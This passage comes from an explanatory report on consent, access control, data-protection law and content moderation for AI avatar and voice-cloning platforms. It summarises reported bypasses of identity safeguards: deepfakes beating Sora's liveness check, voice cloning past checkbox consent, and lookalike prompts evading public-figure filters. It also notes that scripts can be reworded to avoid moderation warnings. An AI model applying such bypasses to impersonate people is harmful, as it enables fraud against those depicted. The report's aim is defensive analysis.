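None of those tests measured the consent checks at Synthesia, HeyGen, D-ID or Microsoft. The closest comparison is a test of Sora, a video app that OpenAI launched in September 2025. Sora's "cameos" feature let people put themselves into AI-generated videos and give other users permission to use their likeness. To set up a cameo, a user had to pass a face scan and a liveness check.

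According to Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, got past these safeguards within 24 hours. Its researchers used public footage from earnings calls and interviews to imitate chief executives and entertainers, and succeeded with every person they tried. The finance chief's webcasts are the same kind of footage.

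In *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours*, Reality Defender's chief executive, Colman, says the Sora 2 app asked users to turn their head and say numbers, as well as to state aloud that they weren't impersonating anyone. Adding a head movement to a passcode therefore doesn't help much if the platform can't recognise a fake that follows the instruction.

Colman doesn't give the number of attempts, and he ends his article by inviting readers to try his company's product. The test shows that the check could fail, but not how often. OpenAI didn't deny the result. It told Ostrovsky that the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system" and that it was continually strengthening Sora. Colman thought that a clever teenager could find the tools. Even if OpenAI was right about the skill involved, a criminal might make the effort to impersonate someone who can approve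 large payments.

Nobody can now repeat the test on Sora. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a narrower focus, and does not mention impersonation. Web and app access was due to end on April 26 and developer access on September 24, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. OpenAI had promised to strengthen the check, but nobody publicly retested the final version of the app.

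The US non-profit Consumer Reports tested voice cloning services with simpler methods and found weaker controls. It chose six companies with free or cheap products and tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. It easily succeeded with four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo). These four had no technical way to confirm the speaker's consent and relied on a ticked box or a similar promise, according to the organisation's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025).

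The other two companies, Resemble AI and Descript, asked customers to speak a particular phrase. Resemble AI also required a live recording, but Consumer Reports easily got around this without a live speaker, according to NBC Miami. Descript's consent statement was harder to fake, except with a voice clone from another service, but IT Brew (2025) reports that Consumer Reports thought Descript's safeguard was easy to bypass too.

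Both descriptions of Descript make sense, because a consent statement is hard to fake from old recordings alone but easy to fake with a voice clone. Four of the six companies would make that clone if the user ticked a box, so the protection a careful company offers depends partly on its less careful competitors. The same is true of avatar platforms that ask the finance chief to read a statement.

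Voice cloning companies may have changed their procedures since the test. In July 2026, however, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a complaint with US regulators alleging that Speechify still used little more than a checkbox to verify consent. The regulators have not yet established whether the allegation is correct.

### Avatars made from photos

An impostor can choose the product with the weakest check, so a strict procedure for avatars made from footage doesn't help much if the same platform has looser checks for avatars made from photos. Photos of a company's finance chief are also easier to find than clips of her talking.

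As described, Synthesia's process for photos is at least as strict as its process for footage, while Vyond relies on the user ticking a box. Microsoft's announcement of its self-service version doesn't explain how the portal checks whether a face is real. D-ID describes its webcam and passcode check for its V3 Instant Avatar, so a customer who wants to animate a still picture should ask which check applies.

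HeyGen's live recording rule covers only avatars made from video, and its wider rules on photos are harder to interpret. Its *Content Moderation Policy* (2024) lists photo avatars separately from custom avatars, and the detailed section on consent refers to custom avatars. Another section bans avatars of any real person without explicit consent, which would include those made from photos. A communications manager who uploads the finance chief's portrait without asking her is clearly breaking the rules, but it is less clear what would stop the manager. HeyGen acknowledges in the same policy that its automated checks vary between features and don't prove that somebody has authorised each voice or use.

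*Meet Lavanya*, a September 2025 article by Warner on HeyGen's website, describes the checks more confidently. According to the article, HeyGen strictly authenticates identity with live video and spoken passcodes, and both software and people review the consent video for an "AI clone". But the article doesn't say whether someone who uploads a photo has to record such a video. Customers should ask HeyGen about this before relying on its checks.

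A photo also contains no voice, so an impostor who wants to impersonate a finance chief convincingly needs to get the voice separately. HeyGen requires the speaker's explicit and informed permission for a voice clone, and customers must keep evidence of it and complete any verification HeyGen requests. If the platform accepts outside audio, though, the impostor could use a voice clone made elsewhere. It would help if platforms checked the voice in finished videos as well as the voice sample customers submit.

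### Faces that are supposed to be invented

With an invented likeness, the platform has nobody to ask for consent, so it has to decide whether the face belongs to a real person. This is difficult because no platform has a picture of everyone. A customer could describe the finance chief's face in a prompt and tell the platform the result is fictional.

Synthesia leaves part of this work to the outside companies whose image models generate the faces, and adds its own controls and tests, according to Voica. It also applies looser content rules to custom avatars, including invented ones, than to stock avatars, because the stock rules protect the actors.

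A check inside the image model is useful because it can refuse a request before a face is generated, but Synthesia doesn't control that check. A provider could change its filter or replace the model, and Synthesia might not notice until it found a problem in its own tests. Voica doesn't name the providers or say what they have promised, so customers can't look up how well the filters work.

These filters probably work best for famous people. An image model has been trained on many pictures of a head of state, and a filter can check for the name in the prompt or the face in the result. The finance chief's name alone is less likely to produce her face, because the training data includes few pictures of her or none, which gives her some accidental protection. If a tool accepts a reference picture, however, the model can use that instead, and a filter that looks for celebrities isn't designed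 to stop the request.

Even filters for famous people can fail. When the news-rating company NewsGuard tested Sora, the app blocked prompts that named certain public figures, but a vague description produced a lookalike at least once, according to The Decoder. NewsGuard tried again with several accounts in mid-October 2025 and couldn't repeat the result. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the filter may have been inconsistent.

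### Bans on public figures

Synthesia prohibits avatars of celebrities, public figures and people who have died. Voica mentions no exception for a public figure who consents, so a company with a famous chief executive should ask before it plans a series of videos. HeyGen allows avatars of public figures who give explicit consent, but using their voices also requires HeyGen's written approval in advance.

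A ban on avatars of public figures is hard to enforce. A platform can search prompts and account details for well-known names, compare uploaded faces with a list of famous ones, or ask moderators to recognise people. Sora tried to block public figures, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some users got around its limits within hours of the public launch. According to Colman, the app also failed to match the synthetic faces in Reality Defender's test to protected people in its database. As of September 2025, HeyGen was still planning to improve its celebrity detection, according to Warner.

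The main problem for most executives is that they aren't on the list. The finance chief of a medium-sized listed company may be unknown to the public but very familiar to her staff, her bank and her suppliers, the people a criminal would want to deceive. Neither Voica's statement nor HeyGen's policy defines a public figure. Synthesia's moderators treat executives as a warning sign when they review photo avatars, but they have to know that she is one. They can't tell that from her face, and an impostor can leave out her job title until the avatar is ready.

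A platform could extend the list to executives, but false matches would increase with every name. Suppose the software has a false match rate of 1 in a million and compares each new face with 1,000 celebrities. About 10 of 10,000 honest applicants would wrongly match somebody. With 100,000 executives on the list, about 950 would. Moderators could clear many of these cases, but people are bad at telling apart strangers who look alike. The platform would also have to collect the faces of 100,000 people who may never have heard of it.

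A smaller, voluntary list would be more practical. The finance chief's company could give a platform her picture and ask it to block any avatar of her that didn't come from the company's own account. This would still depend on face matching, but here the more closely a fake resembled her, the more likely the software would be to find her on the list. She would have to register with every platform separately, and a criminal who used his own software would avoid the list.

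### What the platforms publish about their own tests

Synthesia says it has done red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to misuse a product so that the company can fix what they find. Voica reports that the company completed red teaming specifically on avatars and used the findings to improve how it enforces its rules. The statement doesn't give the number of attempts, the share that succeeded or the types of fake the testers used, so a reader can't tell whether anyone tried to inject a deepfake into a consent recording.

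Warner says that HeyGen is committed to using the latest deepfake detection technology, but gives no error rate. OpenAI's reply about Sora contained no figures either.

Platforms could publish error rates without describing the attacks that succeeded, which they have reason to keep private because the details would help criminals. Biometric Update reported results for all 18 systems in the US government's test even though the organisers had kept the suppliers anonymous, and iProov has published its results from an outside laboratory. An avatar platform could hire a laboratory to test its whole consent process, including the route for photos, under CEN/TS 18099, and publish the share of fakes accepted and the share of genuine people rejected.

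## What does consent cover once the avatar exists?

The finance chief's consent statement sets no limit on who writes for her avatar, what it says or how long the company uses it. Those limits have to come from account settings, company rules, contracts and data protection law.

Many companies start using avatars before they have rules for them. Synthesia's *Scaling Avatars adoption responsibly with our new Avatar Governance Framework* (2026) describes a common pattern in which one team runs a trial, other departments follow within months, and the company's lawyers find that no policy fits. Synthesia now offers such customers a policy template. It recommends controls throughout an avatar's life, including when the employee leaves.

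### Who can write the avatar's lines

In *Avatar Policy Foundation*, a guide for Synthesia's customers, Diaz-Gomes recommends defining four roles: the talent, whose face or voice the avatar reproduces; the owner, who manages permissions; the user, who makes videos; and the approver, who reviews them before release. The finance chief is the talent. If the communications manager holds the other three roles, the manager can publish a statement in the finance chief's name that nobody else has read.

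According to Synthesia's *Who has access to my custom avatar?*, a new custom avatar is available only to the person who created it. That person can share it with named colleagues or with a whole workspace, the shared area where a team keeps its videos. For an executive's avatar, sharing with a few named colleagues is much safer than sharing with the whole workspace.

What colleagues can do with an avatar also depends on how it is shared. According to Diaz-Gomes's *How do I share custom avatars and voices?*, the face and the voice have separate permissions, so a colleague with access only to the finance chief's face can't use her cloned voice. A colleague who receives a photo avatar can also generate new outfits and settings for it. If the finance chief agreed to appear at her desk, she could still be shown on a factory floor in a hard hat. Studio avatars and those made from video don't allow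 such changes, which makes them a better choice for executives. The video company Vidyard is stricter for all avatars. Colleagues can make videos with a shared avatar but can't edit it, according to *How to share your avatar with your teammates*.

All this assumes the finance chief can open the sharing menu. If she used a request link, she may have no account (Synthesia's *How do I complete a personal avatar request?*) and would have to rely on a colleague to tell her who has access. A company could avoid this by giving a login to everyone who has an avatar, even if they never make a video.

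HeyGen controls access mainly through roles. According to HeyGen's *Collaboration and Access Control with Workspaces*, viewers can only watch, creators can make avatars and videos, and super admins can also remove content and invite people. Enterprise customers can let only administrators create custom avatars, or block everyone from creating them. HeyGen's *Admin controls* (2026) recommends this setting for protecting employees' likenesses. It would stop a manager who isn't an administrator from uploading a colleague's old footage to make a second avatar.

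A HeyGen customer can also set up a separate sub-workspace for executives. But by default, everyone in the main workspace can enter every sub-workspace, so an administrator has to change that setting to restrict access.

Synthesia's *Our AI Governance Framework* lists single sign-on among its controls. Employees log in through their company's own login system, so the company can cut off a departing employee in one place, and a thief with an old platform password can't get in. Single sign-on does not stop a colleague with legitimate access from writing something false.

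Logs are of limited help with that problem. Synthesia's *Audit logs* lists the actions that administrators can look up, such as logins, role changes and the use of credits, but it includes no event for sharing an avatar or using one in a video. The sample entry shows that an employee used about 220 seconds of video time, and in which workspace, but not whose face appeared, which the company could learn only from the video itself.

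### Approving each video

The finance chief records her consent before the scripts are written, so somebody has to approve each one later. On HeyGen, enterprise administrators can require approval before anyone downloads a video or shares it publicly, according to the company's *Video approval workflow* (2026). The setting is off by default. When it is on, the video's creator chooses the reviewers, who don't need a HeyGen account, and one approval is enough. If the communications manager invites the finance chief, a lawyer and a deputy, the video can go out as soon as the deputy approves it. Administrators can skip the process.

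The tool checks that a second person has seen the video, but that person doesn't have to be the person it depicts. A company can add a rule that the finance chief must approve every video of her avatar, and make sure the people who write her scripts aren't administrators.

Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy* requires further consent for some uses of a custom avatar. A customer needs "appropriate consent from the individual" before putting the avatar in paid social media advertising or a news broadcast, or using it to imply that the person holds a particular opinion. The list is sensible because these uses affect a person's reputation more than a safety course does. But the policy doesn't describe how a customer should record this consent, and a script can imply an opinion without anybody noticing.

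US film and television actors have negotiated a stronger version. Their union's 2023 agreement with the studios requires producers to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use when they ask for consent to a digital replica. A similar clause for the finance chief might cover "quarterly results updates for staff and investors, in English, until December 2027". A sales pitch in Portuguese would then need a new agreement.

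| Design | Who gives permission | How often | Does the depicted person see the script? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-ID's saved consent | The depicted person | Once, with reuse for later avatars | No |
| Synthesia's sharing | The avatar's owner | Once per colleague or workspace | No |
| Synthesia's use policy | The depicted person | Before certain uses | Not necessarily |
| HeyGen's video approval | Any one reviewer | Before each release, if switched on | Only if she is a reviewer |
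| US actors' agreement | The performer | For each described use | Not necessarily |

Approving every video takes time. Bolton College, a Synthesia customer, added more than 400 videos to its training library in a year, according to *AI human avatars* (Pavis and Lees, 2025), a University of Reading report on British businesses. If one teacher appeared in all of them and spent five minutes checking each, that would take about 33 hours. One permission for the whole series would probably be enough in that case, as long as the teacher can see the finished videos and object. The finance chief has only four updates a year, and mistakes in them could be expensive, so she should approve each one.

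Someone who doesn't speak Portuguese can't properly approve a Portuguese version of what her avatar says, so the company should ask a Portuguese-speaking colleague to compare it with the approved English text.

### When the executive changes job or leaves

If the finance chief becomes chief executive, her avatar still works as before, because none of the controls described so far depends on her job title. The company has to decide whether the old permission still applies and whether her former team should keep access to the avatar.

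Her departure creates a bigger problem because, on Synthesia, the avatar stays in the company's workspace unless she or an administrator deletes it. Colleagues with shared access can keep making new videos. If she never shared it, an administrator can ask Synthesia to transfer ownership. The company will normally close her account, so she will no longer be able to remove access herself. She should therefore end all sharing before her last day, or get a written promise that the company will delete the avatar.

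Once she has left, she has to ask her former employer to remove the avatar. If she contacts Synthesia, it passes her request to the workspace administrator, because it treats the customer as the data controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) and itself as a processor acting on the customer's instructions. This puts her in an awkward position if she left after a dispute. Diaz-Gomes recommends that depicted people be able to review and revoke permissions at any time, but the person who would have to act on her request may be the one who wants to keep the avatar.

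Deleting an avatar on Synthesia does not delete the videos an employer has already made with it. HeyGen lets a customer unpublish a video, but new restrictions on downloads and sharing apply only from the time they are set (HeyGen's *Advanced Enterprise Settings*). Neither company can recall a file someone has saved. The employer therefore needs a list of the videos and where it posted them. It might keep an old results announcement as a dated record but replace a training video that new employees will watch for years.

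In 2015, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled on the case of a man who had agreed in writing to appear in his employer's promotional film, then withdrew his consent and sued after leaving the job. The court held that consent without a time limit didn't end automatically with the job, and that he needed a plausible reason to withdraw it. The decision predates the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, which lets people withdraw consent to data processing at any time. It also concerned a fixed film, whereas an employer can use an avatar to make new statements about the company after the person has left. The case for stopping new videos on the person's last day is therefore much stronger than the case for removing every old one.

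### Can an employee refuse?

Under the GDPR, consent counts only if the person gives it freely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, considers consent a problematic basis for most data processing at work. In its 2020 guidelines, the Board explains that employees depend on their employer and may fear the consequences of saying no.

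The board does allow exceptions, and its example involves filming. A crew plans to record in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Their consent can be valid because anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until the filming ends and suffers no penalty.

An avatar project can meet the same test if the company is ready to use a stock avatar or a willing colleague instead. The finance chief can probably refuse quite easily, since the project exists to save her time. A new support agent may find it harder, especially if the rest of the team has already agreed. A refusal would also be noticeable at a company like Jet BI, a software company that, according to Pavis and Lees, uses avatars of its employees to guide clients through its services.

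The employer could rely on another legal basis, but each has its own difficulties:

- **Contract.** The processing must be necessary for a contract with the employee. This might suit a presenter whom the company hired to provide an avatar, but a finance chief can do her job without one.
- **Legitimate interests.** The employer must have a real interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the employee's interests don't outweigh it. The employee can still object. Cheaper video is a real interest, but the company could usually achieve it with a stock avatar.

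The employer has to choose the legal basis for using the footage to make the avatar, because Synthesia says that decision belongs to its customer. The consent that Synthesia collects from the finance chief on screen covers only Synthesia's identity check and doesn't show that her employer may lawfully use the avatar. A company that relies only on the platform's confirmation may have no valid legal basis for the avatar itself.

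HeyGen's biometric notice cites "our contract with you" as the legal basis for building the avatar. The GDPR allows this basis only if the depicted person is a party to the contract. A freelancer who buys an avatar of herself meets that condition, but the finance chief may not, because the employer signed the contract.

Collective agreements could help employees who have little power to negotiate alone. In Germany, works councils, which employees elect, have a legal say over technical systems that can monitor behaviour or performance. A platform that records who made each video may well be such a system, and a council could then press for rules on refusal, approval and deletion. In Britain, unions including the performers' union Equity have campaigned for stronger protection. Pavis and Lees report that negotiations have started mainly in film and television, and call for similar arrangements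 in education, customer service and public administration.

In the meantime, individual contracts fill the gap, often to the worker's disadvantage. Pavis and Lees describe contracts that assign a worker's likeness and data to the company forever, sometimes as a condition of employment. They want such terms enforceable only if the worker agreed freely, understood the terms and received fair pay. The finance chief's lawyer would probably strike out a perpetual clause, but the support agent is unlikely to have a lawyer.

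### Rules for biometric data

Data protection law treats a video of a face differently from the measurements software uses to identify that face. Under the GDPR, biometric data is in a specially protected category when an organisation uses it to identify someone uniquely. Article 9 bans this use unless an exception applies, and the usual one here is explicit consent.

HeyGen applies this distinction to its avatars in a notice last updated in May 2026. It asks for explicit consent, separately from its general terms, before it compares the face in the footage with the face in the consent recording. The person can withdraw that consent later. HeyGen considers Article 9 irrelevant to building the avatar as long as it isn't identifying anyone.

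The notice sets different time limits for different data and places:

| Data | Where the person lives | When HeyGen deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Face measurements for the consent check | European Economic Area (EEA), UK or Switzerland | Straight after the comparison, typically within minutes |
| Face data that the avatar needs | EEA, UK or Switzerland | Within 60 days after deletion of the avatar or closure of the account |
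| Biometric information | Illinois | Once the purpose is met, or three years after the person's last interaction, whichever comes first |
| Biometric information | Texas | Within one year after the purpose ends |

Suppose the finance chief leaves on March 31 and her former employer deletes the avatar on June 1. If she lives in Europe, HeyGen has until July 31 to destroy the face data. According to Diaz-Gomes, in *What is the time frame to complete a deletion request?*, Synthesia allows itself 90 days from a deletion request, or until August 30 in this case, and confirms in writing when it has finished. Both periods start only when somebody asks for deletion or closes the account. If the employer forgets about the avatar, the platform can keep the data for years.

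The Illinois limit works differently and could surprise an employer. A finance chief in Chicago might record her footage in January 2027 and never use HeyGen again because her team does everything. HeyGen doesn't explain whether a colleague's use of the avatar counts as her interaction. If it doesn't, three years from her last interaction would end in January 2030, even if her avatar still presents the results every quarter. It would be prudent to ask her to renew her consent well before then, which would also give her a chance to reconsider.

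Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a written release before a company collects face geometry or a voiceprint, but it explicitly accepts a release that an employee signs as a condition of employment. European authorities would see that condition as a reason to doubt the consent. People in Illinois can still sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving a financial loss. In Texas, only the state's attorney general can enforce the equivalent law.

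HeyGen may also use videos and face geometry to train its models, if the person has agreed and the customer isn't on an enterprise plan. People can refuse and still get an avatar. If someone withdraws consent, HeyGen deletes their identifiable data within 60 days where technically feasible, but it doesn't treat data that a trained model has irreversibly absorbed as personal data, so refusing at the start is more effective than withdrawing later. Synthesia says it doesn't use customers' data to pre-train its models.

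### Deleting the data while keeping the evidence

Deleting the measurements promptly protects people, because they can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. But if the finance chief claims in two years that she never agreed, HeyGen will no longer have the measurements its software compared, which could have helped settle the dispute.

The GDPR requires an organisation that relies on consent to be able to prove it, but the organisation doesn't need a face template to do so. It can keep the consent wording, the date, the version of the privacy notice and the result of the check. If it also keeps the consent recording, an expert could compare the faces again. The recording is still personal data, so the organisation should restrict access to it and tell the person how long it will be kept.

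The employer shouldn't count on the platform to store proof of consent. HeyGen's notice limits how long it keeps biometric information but gives no period for the consent video. A sensible employer would keep its own copy of the video with the written agreement, because only the agreement is likely to include purposes and an end date. According to the European Data Protection Board, an organisation should keep proof of consent after the processing ends only as long as the law requires or legal claims make necessary. Since old videos may stay online after the avatar is gone, the employer usually has to keep the proof for longer than the avatar exists.

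### Lawsuits so far

The existing cases involve either related products or the companies that used a likeness. Synthesia, HeyGen and D-ID are not defendants in any of the cases below.

The closest case is a proposed class action from July 2024 against Wombo, a Canadian company whose consumer apps animate selfies and make AI avatars. It alleges that Wombo collected and shared Illinois users' face scans without permission (*Class Action Lawsuit Claims Wombo AI Apps Collected, Shared Illinois Users’ Face*). The apps differ from business platforms, but the Illinois law covers face geometry in both.

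In May 2026, a group of journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued Google under the same law. They allege that Google built its voice products using voiceprints extracted from thousands of hours of recorded speech, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. The group also sued Microsoft over voice software, not the avatars it sells. Loevy, the plaintiffs' law firm, lists nine defendants, including the voice cloning company ElevenLabs. If the plaintiffs win, avatar companies may have to show where the training data for their voices came from, as well as who agreed to each clone.

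A third dispute is about the scope of consent. A content creator who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY sued it for allegedly using AI to make and post a video in which she appeared partially nude (Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake*). An employee who objects to how a company uses their avatar might likewise sue their employer, since the employer chose the script and is easier to connect to the harm.

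### The actors behind stock avatars

An actor who becomes a stock avatar gives much broader permission than the finance chief does. The actor doesn't know the customers, can't read the scripts and may never see the videos.

Actors have often been paid little for the use of their likeness. The British actor Connor Yeates signed a three-year contract with Synthesia for €4,600, or about €128 a month, regardless of how many videos customers make, according to The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025). The OECD's *Actor's Image Used Without Consent in AI-Generated TikTok Ads* (2025) reports that Scott Jacqmein, an actor in Dallas, sold rights to his image for $750 with no royalties, and that his avatar appeared in advertisements on TikTok. Experts quoted in *He sold his likeness* (2025) consider such payments low compared with normal rates for commercial actors.

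Some actors still think the deal is reasonable. One told The Star it was decent money for little work. Fetter, an artist who answered an advertisement for TikTok avatars, assumed that somebody would eventually use AI to animate her anyway, and preferred a small payment to none. Her reasoning shows how weak an actor's position can be when copying a face is already easy.

The permitted uses have caused more trouble than the pay. One contract described by The Star ruled out only pornography, alcohol and tobacco. Yeates found his avatar in political propaganda. Jacqmein's avatar appeared in an advertisement in Spanish, which he doesn't speak. Futurism reports that he regrets signing without an agent and would now ask for higher pay and stricter limits. SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, warns that companies often ask performers for far more rights than a project needs.

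Synthesia's customers now need its written consent to use stock avatars in paid social media advertising, television programmes and political campaigns. They also may not suggest that the actor personally holds an opinion or has a medical condition, unless they have an enterprise plan. That exception is hard to justify from the actor's point of view, because viewers can't tell which plan a customer has.

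Withdrawing consent is the hardest part. The South Korean actor Simon Lee discovered that his likeness had been used as a surgeon and a gynaecologist in videos for dubious health cures, and told The Japan Times (2025) that his contract prevented him from having them removed. An end date alone wouldn't solve this, since the contract also has to say whether existing videos must come down. Customers should ask the platform whether theirs would have to come down before they build a training library around one actor's face.

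Customers may also inherit a problem with the original permission. In 2025, the Scottish train operator ScotRail introduced an AI voice from the supplier ReadSpeaker for its announcements. The voice was a clone of the actor Gayanne Potter. Pavis and Lees report that it was made without her knowledge or consent, and that ScotRail faced possible legal action. By contrast, when the fashion company H&M made digital twins of 30 models for its marketing, the models kept ownership of their avatars.

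## How do platforms limit what an avatar may say?

Synthesia, HeyGen and Microsoft all forbid customers from using avatars for fraud, hate speech or sexual content. They differ more on subjects that a business may have good reason to discuss, such as elections, medicines and investments.

Synthesia's rules are the most detailed. Diaz-Gomes's *Disagreeable Content* lists, for each subject, what any avatar may say, what requires a custom avatar and what the company bans. HeyGen has a list of banned subjects and a much shorter list of subjects that require a custom avatar. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* has few rules about subjects and concentrates on deception.

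| Subject | Synthesia, stock avatar | Synthesia, custom avatar | HeyGen | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Historical events | Opinions and campaigns, on enterprise plans only | Banned for every avatar | No deception about elections; no imitation of politicians or officials, even with their consent |
| News | Internal company news, on enterprise plans only | Current events, on enterprise plans only | No separate rule; false claims banned | No separate rule; harmful deception banned |
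| Health | General information; more on enterprise plans | Treatments and testimonials; no miracle cures | False health information banned | Deceptive health content banned |
| Finance | Basic facts; investment topics on enterprise plans | General investment information; no personal advice | Scams banned | No separate rule; deception banned |
| Advertising | Paid social media adverts need Synthesia's written consent | Paid social media adverts need the depicted person's consent | No general ban; no promotion of alcohol, weapons or online gambling | False advertising banned |
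| Impersonation | Banned | Banned, except for respectful parody | Banned without the person's explicit consent | Banned without explicit and valid consent |

HeyGen's political ban is the broadest. It covers opinions, campaigns, lobbying and any "content related to political matters", even for custom avatars. If a finance chief told investors that new tariffs had cut the company's margin by two percentage points, a strict moderator could call that political. On Synthesia, her custom avatar could say it if her employer had an enterprise plan. D-ID instead tries to exclude certain customers. Its *Ethics Manifesto Pledge* (2024) commits the company not to knowingly license its platform to political parties, though a party's supporters could still sign up in their own names.

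Synthesia's rules on impersonation are inconsistent. Its Acceptable Use Policy bans misleading impersonation only in content from "non-enterprise Service plans", although its bans on fraud and phishing cover everyone. *Platform Integrity*, also from Synthesia, forbids using any avatar to impersonate a private or public individual and mentions no exception for enterprise customers. Synthesia should remove the enterprise exception from its Acceptable Use Policy, because employees of large companies can misuse an executive's avatar too.

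Detailed rules can also hinder useful videos. A company that wants to warn staff about fake executives can use a stock avatar for a lesson on impersonation, but Diaz-Gomes lists advice on recognising banking scams as a subject for custom avatars. The Acceptable Use Policy makes allowances for clearly labelled training, but according to Synthesia's *Content Moderation FAQs*, internal use doesn't change a moderation decision. A security team could avoid the problem by using a willing colleague's avatar.

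### Why stock avatars have stricter rules

Synthesia reserves some subjects for custom avatars because the actor behind a stock avatar might disagree with a customer's script, according to Farley's *Guide to Content Moderation*. Many customers also use the same stock avatar, so if one of them makes it praise a politician, people who later see it in another company's safety course may connect the actor, and perhaps the course, with that politician. A custom avatar usually belongs to one customer, and the person it shows can at least ask that customer what it plans to have the avatar say.

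On Synthesia, a stock avatar can't express a personal preference or describe an experience as its own, and a company can't present one as an employee without disclosing that it isn't. Without that disclosure, "I'm Sarah from HR, and I love our new pension plan" would break both rules. Adding a disclaimer doesn't exempt a video from the rules on restricted subjects.

HeyGen allows religious content and educational material about sex or nudity only with custom avatars. HeyGen's *Why is my video pending or rejected?* also advises paying customers to make their own avatar because this significantly improves their chances of approval.

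The rules for stock avatars protect viewers less than they protect actors. Synthesia counts an invented newsreader designed by a customer as a custom avatar, so looser rules apply to it than to a stock avatar. No actor needs protection in that case, but a false report misleads viewers just as badly when the presenter's face is invented.

### Stock avatars in political propaganda

Synthesia already had strict rules for stock avatars when its avatars became known for their use in propaganda. In a 2022 submission to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, it said that it screened all content before release and didn't let stock avatars discuss politics, religion or first-person experiences.

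In late 2022, accounts promoting the Chinese government's views posted videos from an invented broadcaster called Wolf News. One presenter criticised the American response to gun violence, and another stressed the importance of US-China cooperation. Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, identified the presenters as Synthesia avatars in February 2023. None of the clips it found had more than 300 views. Other Synthesia avatars urged people in Burkina Faso to support the military government that had taken power in a coup. In Venezuela, presenters on a supposed news channel called House of News claimed that reports of the country's economic ruin were exaggerated.

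The Burkina Faso videos had a small audience, but they still troubled the actors whose faces they used. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that one of them was Mark Torres, a creative director in London, who had known nothing about the videos and feared that people would think he was involved in the coup. The same avatar had also appeared as the chief executive of a cryptocurrency platform. Whoever made that video used an actor's face and an invented job title instead of copying a real executive.

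Synthesia had already banned the political videos but failed to enforce the ban. The company later added moderators and stricter tools, and it now searches the web for misused videos, according to *Crooks are hijacking AI avatars to use for cybercrime*. It also limits political and news-like content to enterprise customers with custom avatars. Voica (2025) says in *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* that even a bad-weather warning to warehouse staff can get a careful review if it mentions news reports.

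Synthetic presenters have continued to spread political claims. In July 2026 the German research organisation CeMAS found 47 YouTube channels that used AI-generated speakers to discuss politics, and it analysed more than 1,800 videos from 38 of them. The channels had similar content and designs, and their registration dates and periods of activity overlapped. Frühwirth (2026) treats these patterns as a sign of coordination in *This Expert Does Not Exist*. A month later, Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Propaganda vor den Landtagswahlen* (2026) described a deepfake newsreader on YouTube who spread an invented story that the established parties could manipulate postal votes in Saxony-Anhalt's state election to cheat the far-right AfD of victory.

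Commercial scams use similar presenters. The security company Gen Digital found that some of the most common faces in scam videos were AI avatars of nobody real, often in a calm explainer or a news-style segment, though it had expected mostly celebrities. Real actors also appear, as Simon Lee did in the videos for dubious health cures. Actors can recognise themselves and complain, but nobody has that personal reason to object to an invented face, and investigators can't look for it in a platform's catalogue of stock avatars.

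### From script to closed account

On Synthesia, the communications manager may get feedback while still writing the script. In *How does Script Remediation Guidance work in Synthesia?*, Farley describes a tool that highlights passages worth reviewing before the user generates the video. It is always on for smaller plans and off by default for enterprise customers. The tool can help honest users avoid a rejection, but a dishonest user could reword a script until the warnings disappear. That risk is greatest on the smaller plans, because Synthesia probably knows less about those customers.

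The formal check starts when the manager clicks "Generate". Classifiers, which are programs trained to sort content into categories, assess the script before Synthesia makes any video. The company trains them on its own past decisions. In June 2026 it announced that it would add tools from Cinder, a moderation company. Voica (2026), in *Why we're partnering with Cinder*, says the tools include an AI agent that reconsiders every automated decision and sends only difficult cases to a person.

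Other platforms divide moderation differently. HeyGen's system flags certain words and phrases, then marks the video "pending" or "rejected". D-ID screens uploaded pictures with another company's software, which may block a picture that seems to show a public figure, according to D-ID's *Why was my image blocked by moderation?*. Microsoft requires customers to put strong technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs, so a business that uses its avatar service has to do some of the moderation itself.

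Synthesia's human moderators consider the subject, the type of avatar and the purpose of the whole video, as Diaz-Gomes explains in *Understanding Synthesia's Manual Review Process*. Earlier approvals don't bind them, so when a company updates its annual training video, they could reject a sentence they accepted the year before. Farley tells customers to contact support if a review takes more than 24 hours. A company using an avatar to present quarterly results needs to submit the script early enough to allow for a delay, but an outside moderator might then read the figures before investors do. The company should ask Synthesia who can see a flagged script and what confidentiality rules apply to those people.

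If a moderator rejects a video, Synthesia tells the user which policy it broke but not which words broke it. Until early 2026, the user could also lose access to the whole video, including earlier versions. In April 2026, Voica announced that rejected videos now stay editable. The user can correct the script and resubmit it, and keeps any earlier version that broke no rule.

Synthesia lets paying customers appeal each moderation decision once, and a different moderator reviews the case within 48 hours, according to its *Content Moderation Appeals*. People on the free plan can't appeal. HeyGen accepts appeals by email but doesn't guarantee a reply, and it uses a different moderator only where possible. D-ID offers a manual review of blocked pictures to customers on its Advanced plan or higher.

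Synthesia issues a final warning after repeated rejections and permanently bans the user if one more script is rejected, as Farley explains in *What happens when I receive a final warning for a policy violation?*. The company closed 787 accounts for repeated violations in 2025. A ban is a much more serious threat to a business that keeps hundreds of training videos on the platform than to a fraudster who is willing to open another account under a new name.

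### Checking before generation or after publication

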